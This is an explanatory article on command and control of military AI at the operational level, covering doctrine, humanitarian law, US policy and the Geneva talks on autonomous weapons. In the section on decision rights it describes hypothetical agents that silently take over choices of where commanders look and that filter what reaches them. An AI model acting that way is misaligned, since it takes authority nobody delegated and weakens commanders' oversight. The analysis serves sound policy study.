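# Command and control of military AI systems at the operational level

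## Operational-level command and the AI systems used in it

The operational level of war is where a headquarters plans and directs a whole campaign. It lies between strategy, where a government decides what a war is for, and tactics, where units fight. Armed forces call the direction of their units "command and control", or C2, and they have begun to use artificial intelligence for it. Some of the software sorts intelligence reports, some drafts plans or proposes targets, and some runs weapons that can find and attack a target on their own.

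Most public argument about military AI concerns autonomous weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, a study written for Danish defence policymakers, Trabucco and Larsen (2025) argue that attention should shift to the operational level, to the headquarters whose plans send tactical systems into action. This matters because a campaign plan based on a misreading of the enemy misdirects every unit under it, whether or not any of them has autonomous weapons.

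### One campaign at three levels

The Falklands War of 1982 clearly illustrates the three levels of war. After Argentina seized the islands on 2 April, a small war cabinet in London under Margaret Thatcher made the strategic decision to recover them, by force if diplomacy failed. At the operational level, Admiral Sir John Fieldhouse, at a headquarters in Northwood on the edge of London, had to turn that aim into a campaign to win enough control of the sea and air around the islands, put troops ashore and advance on the capital. The battalion that fought for the settlement of Goose Green at the end of May was fighting at the tactical level.

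NATO's *AJP-3*, the alliance's main doctrine for joint operations, describes the operational level as the link between tactical activity and strategic objectives. Winning a battle matters mainly as a means to those objectives. The doctrine also justifies a headquarters between the two levels on practical grounds, because several tactical commands often need the same scarce capability and someone has to control and allocate it. Submarines were such a capability in the 1982 Falklands War, and the British headquarters at Northwood directed them itself.

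A single decision can involve more than one level. On 2 May the submarine HMS Conqueror was shadowing the Argentine cruiser General Belgrano outside the exclusion zone that Britain had declared around the islands. The submarine's captain could not attack under the rules in force, and neither Fieldhouse nor the admiral with the aircraft carriers could change them. The war cabinet changed them that day, and Conqueror sank the cruiser within hours.

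### What a joint headquarters does

A joint headquarters directs forces from more than one service, and in NATO usually from more than one country. The commander and a chief of staff oversee numbered directorates: J2 for intelligence, J3 for operations, J4 for logistics, J5 for plans and J6 for communications. Joint Staff J7's *Joint Headquarters Organization, Staff Integration, and Battle Rhythm* (2019), a guide by Pentagon trainers who observe such headquarters, describes how the work is also divided by time. One cell in the operations directorate runs current operations, another prepares future operations, and the plans directorate works further ahead. A joint operations centre, staffed around the clock, typically covers the next 72 to 96 hours.

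Suppose the intelligence staff reports that an enemy division is moving towards a port on which the campaign depends. The headquarters forms a planning team for that one problem. The team draws on standing working groups, such as those for targeting, rules of engagement and intelligence collection, whose members bring expertise from their directorates. It develops several courses of action, which are candidate plans for dealing with the enemy division. The directorate heads vet them, and the team takes them to a board, a meeting with the authority to decide. The commander chooses one, the staff writes the order, and the operations centre tracks what happens next.

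A headquarters handles many such problems at once, so it keeps a timetable, which soldiers call the battle rhythm. The timetable includes a daily update brief, where the commander hears the state of the campaign and gives guidance, and it leads up to the boards where decisions are due. It fills up easily, and Joint Staff J7 describes headquarters with more than a hundred kinds of meeting to choose from and 30 to 40 in use at a time. There are too few lawyers and political advisers to attend every meeting where they are wanted, and software that produces plans faster does not increase their number.

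The trainers also report that, "without exception", headquarters built around the commander's decisions outperform those built around staff process. They are experienced observers, but they give no measurements to support this judgement.

The output of an operational headquarters is mostly orders. An operation order assigns missions, forces and limits for a phase of the campaign. Many headquarters add a daily directive, the "night orders", which summarises the situation, restates the commander's guidance and passes on tasks from that day's boards. Headquarters also issue more specialised instructions. *From Strategy to Orders* (Vestner, 2023) lists targeting directives, which restrict what forces may strike and how much incidental damage they may risk, and tactical directives, which regulate a type of mission or the use of a particular weapon.

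### Command, control and what a commander hands down

Command is the authority to set purpose, assign forces and accept risk, together with accountability for the result. Control is adjusting forces and conditions as events unfold, within the bounds command has set. In the Falklands War, sending the task force to retake the islands and accepting that ships would be lost were acts of command, while moving a frigate to cover a gap in the air defences was an act of control.

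NATO calls command an "intrinsically deliberate, human activity" and ties it to a named commander, who bears personal responsibility. It treats control as work that a staff often carries out on the commander's behalf. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, distinguish the two functions in much the same way but leave open who, or what, performs either, because they want to be able to describe a machine taking over a function before arguing about whether doctrine permits it.

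Two arguments support keeping command with people, one based on capability and the other on accountability. On capability, Vestner repeats an argument from 2017 that AI systems would struggle to set goals, priorities and constraints, and so would take on control tasks but not command. Such arguments become outdated quickly as AI improves. The accountability argument does not depend on how good the software is. A court martial can try a commander and a government can dismiss one, but neither can do the equivalent to a program.

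Commanders delegate authority down the chain of command. In NATO, member states first transfer forces to the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, each on its own conditions, and that officer delegates authority to the commanders below. No commander can delegate more authority than he or she received, and whoever delegates it can change the terms later. The subordinate stays responsible to the superior for carrying out the task.

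The commander hands down authority along with an intent, which is a short statement of the operation's purpose, method and desired end state. *Understanding Command and Control* (Alberts and Hayes, 2006) examines the American definition of intent, which covers purpose and end state but treats a statement of acceptable risk as optional. Alberts and Hayes object to this because, they argue, risk can be left unstated only if training and doctrine have already given everyone the same sense of it and the situation is normal. A brigade commander with twenty years in the same army may well know how many casualties "seize the port quickly" allows for, but there is no reason to assume that a planning program's output will reflect the same limit.

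Intent matters most under mission command, in which superiors state the purpose and limits and subordinates choose the method. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, trace this approach to the Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke the Elder, who preferred general directives to detailed orders because battlefields had become too large for one person to see. German regulations between the world wars delegated decisions further down, to junior leaders. American doctrine now calls for "decentralized execution based upon mission-type orders".

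Good communications make it easier for senior people to take decisions that belong to somebody else. In 1982, Northwood used a satellite link to order the brigade commander ashore to attack Goose Green, which he would rather have left alone. Simonetti and Tripodi expect this temptation to grow as networks show every level of command the same live picture. Commanders who could once only guide their subordinates can now direct units themselves, and political leaders who can watch a platoon may bypass the operational headquarters, including the staff whose job is to advise against bad ideas. Simonetti and Tripodi argue from history and the design of the technology, and do not count how often this happens. The risk they identify exists even when machines take no decisions themselves.

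Rules of engagement are another kind of limit: directives that state when and how a military may use force. They combine military need with political policy, within the law. Military lawyers usually draft them, and soldiers often carry a simplified version on a card. The rule that held Conqueror back until 2 May was one such rule. Vestner argues that rules of engagement suit AI systems well because they can specify a zone, a list of permitted tasks or a time limit outside which a system must not act, and can require its operator to refer unforeseen cases up the chain of command.

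### Three kinds of AI system

A decision-support system analyses information or recommends options and leaves the decision to a person. This broad category includes maps that mark probable enemy vehicles and programs that rank courses of action. Trabucco and Larsen find such systems both in tactical command posts and in the headquarters that plan major operations.

An agentic AI system pursues an assigned goal over many steps, choosing its own sources, tools and subtasks. As Richard and colleagues outline it, an operator gives the system an objective, and a control program called the orchestrator breaks it into tasks. The orchestrator passes these to a large AI model, which picks a tool, such as a database query or a request to a sensor. The result goes into memory and becomes the input for the next step. The orchestrator may also assign some tasks to other agents. In June 2026, the United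 States launched Agent Network, a system of this kind for battle management.

They single out seven properties that set agents apart from earlier software:

- An agent keeps a memory across sessions and across changes of operator.
- It can reorder its priorities as circumstances change, without instruction.
- The set of platforms and tools it connects to can grow after certification.
- Its possible actions are open-ended, so designers cannot list them in advance.
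- It chooses which sources to query.
- Because each step feeds the next, small variations pile up, and the same starting point can lead to quite different results.
- It delegates to other agents, often in ordinary language.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. In January 2023, Vestner wrote that no existing weapon could attack people without prior human authorisation. Trabucco and Larsen cite press reports that Ukraine was using the Saker Scout drone in a fully autonomous mode by October that year. The drone uses machine learning to recognise objects and can navigate by sight when the enemy jams satellite signals.

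The three definitions overlap because they use different criteria. A decision-support system is defined by who takes the decision, an agent by how the software works, and an autonomous weapon by what the system can do to a target. An agent that drafts plans for a commander is also a decision-support system, but it acts before anyone approves a plan, by querying databases and perhaps redirecting a sensor.

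A system with a human "in the loop" waits for a person to approve each action, while one with a human "on the loop" acts unless a person intervenes. If the operator does nothing, only the second system acts. A 2012 US policy similarly distinguished semi-autonomous and human-supervised weapons from fully autonomous ones.

A person can be described as "in the loop" or "on the loop" without having the time or the knowledge to judge. Richard and colleagues warn against inferring oversight from the mere presence of an operator. In 2003 the algorithms of an American Patriot air-defence battery misclassified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile, and the battery shot it down even though people were part of the system. At the operational level, a commander may also approve a plan or a list of targets and never see the individual actions that follow, so the same arrangement can look like "in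 the loop" from the commander's position and "on the loop" from the weapon's.

### Who decides, who communicates, who knows

Official definitions of command and control focus on the legal distribution of authority. Alberts and Hayes found this focus of little use for research. With specialists from NATO and other countries, they identified three dimensions that describe any command arrangement: the allocation of decision rights (who may decide what), the pattern of interaction (who communicates with whom and how), and the distribution of information (who knows what).

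These dimensions describe how an organisation actually operates, which may differ from what its documents say. A colonel may hold a right on paper that tradition or poor training keeps him from using, and information passes between friends as well as through reporting lines. Practice can also vary within an organisation and with the situation. Its intelligence staff may work quite differently from its logistics staff, and a crisis differs from a war. The dimensions also affect one another. Decision rights come first because they shape who talks to whom, and together these largely determine who knows what. This knowledge may then change who decides in practice.

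No single approach to command suits every problem. Central decisions and planned flows of information work well in a slow, familiar conflict but badly in a fast one. A conflict can also seem more familiar than it is. Alberts and Hayes note that the French army prepared in the 1930s for a German attack it believed it understood.

Richard and colleagues apply the scheme to agents and conclude that an agent shifts all three dimensions at once, often without the organisation explicitly deciding on the change. In one scenario that illustrates how this happens, an agent maintains the operating picture, a common map of who is where, for a group of warships. It draws on radar, aircraft, underwater sensors and allied reports.

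The agent changes who holds decision rights. It judges where the picture has gaps and picks the sensors to query, a choice an intelligence officer used to make. If it keeps querying the radars about the north, the commander will reason about the north, although nobody has given the agent authority over where the commander looks. The pattern of interaction changes too. Officers who used to telephone a submarine's staff about an odd contact now read the agent's merged version, so they no longer have the conversation in which one of them might have voiced a doubt. The agent's memory also carries information across changes of watch. The officer who comes on duty at midnight inherits a picture shaped by earlier judgements, including which contacts to discount, and may not know that these judgements were made.

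In one planning scenario, an orchestrating agent takes a campaign objective from the commander, splits the work among three other agents that model supply, strikes and intelligence collection, and merges their outputs into courses of action. In the headquarters that Joint Staff J7 describes, a logistics officer sits in the working group, objects if the fuel will not last, and reports back to the J4. When agents exchange summaries instead, a fuel problem reaches the commander only if the orchestrator passes it on.

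Both scenarios are illustrations. Richard and colleagues inferred the strains from the properties of agents and did not test any system, so the size of the effect in a working headquarters is unknown. Human staffs also depart from their organization charts all the time, as Alberts and Hayes observed, but headquarters have long-established ways of catching this. A commander writes terms of reference for senior staff, and a chief of staff approves a charter for each regular meeting, with its purpose, inputs and outputs. An agent's choice of what to query gets no such review unless somebody adds one.

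Simpler software can change the third dimension by itself. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI chief credits the Maven Smart System, the American military's main data platform, with replacing "six, eight, ten" separate analysis systems. Staffs that share one tool can pool what they know more easily, but they lose some chances to notice when two tools disagree.

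### Command systems in late 2026

NATO runs its own version of Maven, made by the American company Palantir. It takes in and labels data from all domains, and staffs can add applications to it much as they would on a phone. According to Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*, published on 30 November 2026, it reached initial operating capability earlier that year. Everyone in Allied Command Operations, which covers the strategic headquarters and the operational commands below it, has access to it, and NATO intends to extend it to the rest of its organisation. Colonel Arnel David, who directs the rollout, told Forces News that generals and admirals support the system, but that officers of his own rank, who run a headquarters from day to day, resist it and would rather stay with PowerPoint.

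**United Kingdom.** All 32 NATO member states have access to the alliance's Maven system, so British officers can work with it at NATO's strategic and operational levels. In 2022, the Ministry of Defence issued its own AI strategy, which Vestner summarises as adoption "at pace and scale", with closer ties to industry. The strategy is a statement of policy for the armed forces as a whole.

Trabucco and Larsen (August 2025) describe platforms in Ukraine that analyse large volumes of sensor and signals data to make targeting suggestions in real time and forecast supply needs. Drones with computer vision also contribute by monitoring Russian troop movements. They interpret this as a shift from AI in individual weapons towards systems that support planning, targeting and the deployment of forces at every level of command. Their most specific example, the Saker Scout, is a tactical system.

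**China.** The 2019 defence white paper set the aim of "informatising" the armed forces and included AI capabilities in that modernisation. A 2017 national AI plan mentioned the military only briefly, mainly to call for joint civilian and military research. Vestner treats both documents as guides to how China intends to develop and acquire AI, but they are too old to show which levels of the Chinese command use it now.

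## What law and policy require a human to decide

No treaty in force deals specifically with military AI. A headquarters using such systems has to work from international humanitarian law, which governs how parties may fight, and its own government's policy. In a March 2026 Reuters report carried by ThePrint, advocates of new rules complain that humanitarian law places obligations on states and individuals but not on machines. A duty therefore stays with the commander or the staff, whatever software they use to meet it.

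### The duties of people who plan attacks

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. An object can be a military objective by its nature (a tank), its location (a mountain pass), or its purpose or use (a school where a battalion has set up its staff), but only if destroying or capturing it brings a definite military advantage. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution is the duty to take practical steps to spare civilians before and during an attack.

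Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, turns these principles into tasks. Its Article 57 gives several of them to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". These people must:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective;
- choose weapons and tactics that avoid civilian harm, or at least minimise it;
- refrain from launching an attack that they expect to cause disproportionate harm.

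When several targets offer a similar advantage, attackers must choose the one that endangers civilians least. They must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be disproportionate.

A pilot flying towards a set of coordinates usually cannot tell who is in the building. The people who can find out work in a headquarters, where they have the intelligence files, choose the weapon and can delay the strike by a day. If a division is advancing on a port, the analyst who proposes a rail bridge as a target, the planner who picks the hour and the commander who approves the strike are all planning or deciding an attack. When Switzerland ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions in 1982, it declared that the duties to take precautions in attack bound only commanders at battalion level and above. It dropped that reservation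 in 2005. An operational headquarters is above battalion level, so it has to take the precautions with or without the reservation.

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary, so headquarters work such as forecasting fuel use does not count as one. Military operations in general, including troop movements, fall under a looser duty of "constant care" to spare civilians. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions as binding.

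The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999 shows how verification can fail before a crew takes off. American planners meant to hit a Yugoslav arms procurement agency but identified the wrong building, and the strike killed three people. The planners had checked the target against several databases, but these still listed the embassy at its old address. The aircrew hit the target they were ordered to hit, so only those who had prepared it could have prevented the mistake. Checking a target with several AI tools would give no better protection if they all drew on the same outdated source.

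### What a reasonable commander has to know

Courts judge these decisions by the information available at the time. In 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic, retreating through northern Norway, ordered his troops to destroy the houses of Finnmark because he expected a Soviet pursuit, which largely did not come. A tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of that charge in 1948 because the danger could have looked real to him at the time, though it convicted him on other charges. The Yugoslavia tribunal stated the test more precisely in its 2003 judgment of Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the siege of Sarajevo. It asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Lawyers call this the reasonable commander standard.

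The words "reasonable use" are the part of the standard that matters for AI. An AI recommendation is information, and the commander who receives it has to know how reliable it is. Trabucco and Larsen, who drew on doctrine, case studies and seven interviews with Danish and American experts, recommend that commanders get enough information about a tool's training, testing and risks to meet the standard.

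If a program proposes 200 buildings as enemy command posts, and nine out of ten such proposals were right in tests, the commander should expect about 20 mistakes, and probably more if the tests were done in open desert and the campaign is in a city. The kind of error also matters, and a commander who knows only the overall error rate could not foresee it. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), in the South Korean weekly 한겨레21 (Hankyoreh 21), gives the example of a system that learns to recognise riflemen as people holding something long and thin, and so picks out civilians with umbrellas or crutches.

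Nobody expects a commander to inspect an AI tool's training data. Commanders already rely on intelligence officers whose sources they never meet, and relying on a well-tested tool may be just as reasonable. It is no longer reasonable if the staff has seen the tool fail in similar conditions, or if nobody has asked whether it does. The duty to verify can also favour using AI. If a program reliably detects signs of civilian life that analysts miss, and the headquarters has it available, failing to use it is hard to reconcile with doing "everything feasible".

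Governments disagree about how much foresight the law demands. At the September 2026 round of UN talks on autonomous weapons, Israel's delegation argued that attackers must make reasonable efforts to assess expected harm using the information they have, but that the law does not require them to foresee a weapon's own effects before using it, since surprises are common in battle. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) took a stricter view. Its delegate said that existing rules require the people who use a weapon to be able to foresee what it will do, direct it and limit its effects, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). On this view, a commander who cannot roughly predict what a system will do in a particular town may not use it there.

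### The American directive on autonomous weapons

National policy can add to the law. The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive uses the usual definition of an autonomous weapon system and calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

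The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government said that the right level of human judgment over the use of force varies with the weapon, the setting and the task, and that such judgment does not require manual control of the weapon. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding when, where and why to release a system that then finds its own targets.

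Autonomous weapons also need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times, joined by the under secretary for research at the development stage and the one for acquisition at the fielding stage. The deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. Several kinds of system do not need it at all:

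- semi-autonomous weapons;
- weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attack, if an operator supervises them and they fire at objects rather than people;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels in the same way;
- systems that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.

These systems still have to allow for appropriate human judgment. Cyber capabilities, mines and unarmed platforms fall outside the directive altogether.

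The 2023 definitions seem to have still been in force in mid-2026. In July 2026, Tan argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that they needed an update, and complained that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. In June, the president had told the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). Such an order puts pressure on a slow review without necessarily changing the written rules for it. It is unclear whether the department has amended the directive since then, so a staff should check the current version before relying on it.

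For a headquarters, the directive's larger limitation is that it covers only weapons. Suppose a program ranks 300 possible targets, an officer approves the list, and crews fire ordinary guided missiles. The missiles are semi-autonomous because a person formally selected their targets, and the program is not a weapon. The directive therefore requires no senior approval for the program, although three senior officials must approve a drone that selects its own targets before it enters service. The department's 2020 ethical principles for AI cover such a program and call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", but they have no comparable approval step. Trabucco and Larsen also consider it unsettled how far the legal review of new weapons applies to decision-support systems.

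### Three standards for human involvement

Outside the United States, the argument has centred on what people must be able to do when a weapon selects its own targets. The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, told the UN talks in March that real accountability is possible only with meaningful human control over weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) calls for a ban on systems that inherently lack such control. The organisation cares more about the ban than the phrase and would accept other wording.

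The United States uses the phrase "appropriate human judgment". Israel has a similar concern about the alternatives. Its delegate told the September talks that combining "judgment" with "control" encourages people to infer a duty of continuous supervision, although commanders can exercise judgment through design, mission planning and the decision to activate a system.

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks, used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as a compromise in paragraph 6 of his draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*. He had asked delegations whether humanitarian law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and engages targets, or whether people can sometimes exercise that control earlier, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a newsletter from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows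 the talks. Pakistan had given the clearest explanation of the two terms. Judgement means deciding whether the target is lawful, whether the civilian harm would be excessive and whether the attackers have taken feasible precautions, and control means being able to start, stop or change the attack based on those decisions.

The table shows how the standards differ when applied to one hypothetical campaign decision. An enemy armoured brigade is moving at night along 40 kilometres of coastal road that refugees also use. The headquarters has loitering munitions, which are drones that circle, search for vehicles and dive on them. The staff asks the commander to approve their use for three nights. None of the standards has an agreed test, so the table gives a plausible reading of each.

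| Standard | Before release | While the munitions search |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate human judgment | The commander judges from tests and intelligence that the attack is lawful, and may do so once for all three nights. | Nobody has to watch unless the commander or national policy requires it. |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | The commander also sets limits on targets, area and duration that suit a road with refugees on it. | An empty road might need no supervision; this one probably needs an operator who can stop the attack. |
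| Meaningful human control, read strictly | The commander must understand how the munitions will behave here, and may not use a type that rules out control. | A person with a current view of the road checks targets and can call off each strike. |

Before release, a careful commander would do much the same under all three. They differ if a refugee column turns onto the road on the second night. Article 57 requires the attacker to suspend an attack when it becomes apparent that the harm would be disproportionate, but this may not become apparent to anyone if nobody is watching. Under the American formula, the commander should account for that risk in the original judgment. Advocates of stricter standards doubt that a judgment made two days earlier can cover it.

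Under any of these formulas, the limits proposed in ICRC (2026) would ban autonomous weapons that target people and allow the rest to attack only objects that are military by nature. On the coastal road, the munitions could then attack tanks but not a civilian bus that the brigade had commandeered. The bus is a military objective only because of how it is being used, and it might be carrying refugees again an hour later.

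There is also dispute over whether any of this is already law. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that in January 2026 the chair moved the judgement-and-control standard from the part of the draft that restated existing law to the part with obligations specific to autonomous weapons. The ICRC maintains that existing law requires people to control a weapon's effects in each attack, though not necessarily the weapon itself. If the ICRC is right, a headquarters has to meet that requirement now, however the talks end.

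### What governments decided in Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified and whose members decide by consensus. An expert group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement. The number of states that supported negotiating on that basis grew from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

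To get consensus, delegations cut a good deal in the last week. Hankyoreh 21 compared the final text with the June draft and found that these provisions had gone:

- a ban on using an autonomous weapon whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires;
- a requirement that states be able to predict, trace and explain how the weapon works;
- a rule against substantial changes to targets or mission settings during operation without a person's approval;
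- a limit on the number of engagements.

Russia, India and Israel objected that terms such as "explainable" were unclear, and a University of Nottingham representative supplied definitions the next day. Turkey called absolute predictability unrealistic for learning systems, and Pakistan replied that it wanted systems to be predictable but not absolutely so. The United States opposed the clause banning weapons with unforeseeable effects, arguing that it duplicated the general duty to obey the law. Austria protested that no delegation had challenged the clause in years of drafting.

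Delegations changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". Portugal and Pakistan feared that "control" without "human" before it could mean control by a machine. Britain supported the new order because it saw people as only one source of control, alongside technical limits and governance, so long as human judgment implements the law. An operational headquarters can work with the British reading, but only if the technical limits implement a judgment that someone has made.

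On 21 November, the full membership agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). It left open whether the accord would be binding. According to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The News International, about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia had told a preparatory meeting in September that states should choose their own forms of human control, as recorded in the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Under the consensus rule, any one of the three opposing countries can also block a treaty in 2028.

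How much headquarters software new rules would cover is equally unsettled. The expert report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated with the weapon. The lawyer Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the looser wording might cover an analysis program merely because its output can feed a network that includes an autonomous weapon. The chair says the meaning has not changed. If the broad reading Sari describes prevails, the Geneva rules would cover some software that the American directive leaves out, but probably not a program whose every recommendation requires a person's approval.

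### The cost in speed and lives

The case against fixed requirements for human control is clearest in air defence. In September, Singapore's delegate objected to a proposal that people keep the capacity to act on their judgment throughout a system's operation, arguing that incoming threats may leave only seconds, too few for anyone to intervene meaningfully. Singapore's example was hypothetical, but in May 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The ship had a gun that could fire automatically at incoming missiles, but its crew had left it on standby. Even in automatic mode, the gun might not have stopped the missiles, because the ship's superstructure may have blocked its line of fire.

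Delay can also harm civilians if a machine would have recognised a target more accurately than a tired crew. Russia argues that autonomous weapons have large advantages in this respect, which is partly why it opposes new restrictions.

Defenders of human control reply that these arguments count against requiring a person to approve every shot, which most defenders do not demand. The ICRC's requirement of control over effects allows a commander to switch a ship's defences to automatic after setting what they may fire at, where and for how long. Fast engagements can also kill friendly forces. In 2003, the crew of a Patriot battery had little time to question the computer's classification before the battery shot down a British Tornado.

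Commanders usually have more time to decide at the operational level. The decision to close the coastal road takes hours or days, and requiring the commander to consider the refugees adds little to that. The hard cases are targets that appear briefly, such as a missile launcher that leaves its shelter for ten minutes. If approval takes fifteen minutes, the launcher escapes and may fire on a city. A headquarters can shorten the delay by deciding in advance which targets an officer may approve alone and which ones a system may engage within set limits. Those decisions are lawful only if the people who make them know enough about the system and the place to foresee the likely harm.

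## Placing AI systems in the chain of command

Before a headquarters lets a system act within limits, it has to settle who is in charge of the system, which involves three roles. The owner keeps the system running and controls its software version, data connections and permissions. The tasker gives it work. The answerable commander accepts the risk of using it and has to explain the result to a superior.

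Different people often run an AI system, give it tasks and act on its output. Suppose an agent forecasts how much fuel a force defending a port will have. The communications directorate runs the software, the logistics directorate gives it tasks every morning, and the commander uses its forecast to time a counter-attack. The communications staff disconnect a depot's stock feed for maintenance without telling logistics. The next forecast counts fuel that has already left the depot, and the counter-attack stalls. The commander answers for a failure that neither directorate noticed. The headquarters could prevent most such failures by naming one officer for each system who must be told of every change to it and can refuse changes during an operation.

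### Operational control, tactical control and support

Armed forces have long lent units to one another, and they have standard terms for how much authority the borrower gets over a unit. An example of such a loan is a squadron of 40 uncrewed boats that a navy sends to help defend the port.

Operational control is the authority to organise and employ a force, give it tasks, set its objectives and direct it towards the mission. Under American doctrine, a commander with operational control of the boats may split them into four groups and switch one group from patrolling to hunting mines. NATO defines the term more narrowly. Its operational control covers specific missions or tasks, usually limited by function, time or place, and does not let the commander employ parts of the unit separately. Doing so requires a wider authority called operational command. The difference matters more for the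 boats than for a frigate, which operates as a single unit.

Tactical control is the detailed, usually local direction of the movements needed for an assigned task. An officer who holds it for two days can send the boats into a particular bay but cannot reorganise them or give them a new mission.

In a support relationship, the boats stay under their own commander, who must help another force. The superior who sets up the arrangement states its purpose, priority and duration. The officer defending the harbour might ask for warning of anything approaching from the north, and the squadron commander would decide how to provide it.

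When a unit is placed under another commander, its training, discipline and maintenance normally stay with the service or country that provided it. For AI-controlled boats, maintenance includes software updates, and an update could change how the boats tell fishing vessels from attackers while that commander is directing them. The order transferring the boats should therefore name who may approve updates until the boats are returned.

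The same terms can describe authority over a software agent. Operational control would mean setting its objective, combining it with other agents and deciding which databases and tools it may use. An officer with tactical control could give it tasks, but only within permissions someone else had set. In a support relationship, one staff would run the agent and another would receive its output.

Traditional command relationships fit AI agents poorly in one respect. Assigning boats to one commander takes them away from another, but a headquarters can copy an agent for five staffs in an afternoon. The copies start out identical but diverge as each builds up its own memory. An order that gives a directorate control of "the planning agent" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which copy and what permissions that copy has. The copies also compete for resources that cannot be copied, so if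 two of them request the same surveillance drone, an officer with authority over both has to rank the requests.

### Existing units, a separate command or a central cell

The simplest arrangement leaves AI systems with the units and staffs that use them. An infantry brigade has its own drones, for example, and the intelligence directorate has its own analysis software. The people who task a system know the ground or the subject, and the results affect them directly. Brandon Carr of the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, told its magazine Responsible Statecraft that many future robots will be part of a soldier's personal equipment, and that such technology "does not lend itself to a unified command with centralized control".

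This arrangement fails because units work separately. Each buys its own types of system, and what one unit learns about a jammed data link may never reach the others. DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026) describes how the American services developed uncrewed systems separately, with little connection between their equipment or strategies.

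A separate command gives the new forces one senior officer who can train operators, set up their careers and argue for money. It also addresses a problem that central buying leaves unsolved, which is how to turn equipment into forces and deliver them to commanders. The Pentagon's Replicator programme, which tried to field large numbers of drones quickly, ran into technical and procurement trouble, and the department dissolved it in 2025. A Senate staffer told reporters that Replicator had bought equipment without a coherent way of doing this.

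The main danger of a separate command is that it divides control of forces fighting in the same place. If the infantry in a valley answer to one commander and the drones above them to another, the infantry have to request support from drones they might otherwise control, and two headquarters have to agree before either changes the plan. In AFA (2026), the Air & Space Forces Association told senators that a new American command would "greatly complicate" the development, purchase and use of every service's uncrewed systems. The association campaigns for two services that would lose some control, so its opposition is unsurprising, but its point about use is sound. Another critic, in an article reposted by Common Dreams, warns that a command's functions and staff tend to survive elsewhere after its headquarters closes.

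A central AI cell is a small team, perhaps fifteen people under the chief of staff, that runs the software for every directorate. It makes good use of scarce specialists and can keep a single register of versions and permissions. It can also notice when the intelligence estimate and the target list draw on the same satellite feed, which makes their agreement weak evidence that either is correct.

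Planners may have to wait for the cell, whose specialists can become as overbooked as a headquarters' lawyers already are. If only the cell knows how to word a task for the planning agent, it also decides in practice which options the planners see, though nobody gave it that authority. When a plan fails, the planners can blame the cell's wording, and the cell can reply that it only ran their request.

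A force can combine the three arrangements. The cell might own headquarters software while the directorates task it, and a separate command might train drone units and then hand them over to the commander who will fight with them. This keeps specialists together without giving them the campaign decisions. It works only if the handover is complete, and it is still unclear whether it is in the American case.

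### The planned US Autonomous Warfare Command

The United States moved towards a separate command for autonomous systems in stages. In April 2026 General Francis Donovan, the head of US Southern Command, ordered an autonomous warfare command for his theatre, as announced in U.S. Southern Command's *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then planned a national "sub-unified command", according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth signals new autonomous warfare sub-unified command*. A sub-unified command is a joint headquarters within a combatant command, which is a top-level US headquarters responsible for a region or a function. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would permit a full combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems.

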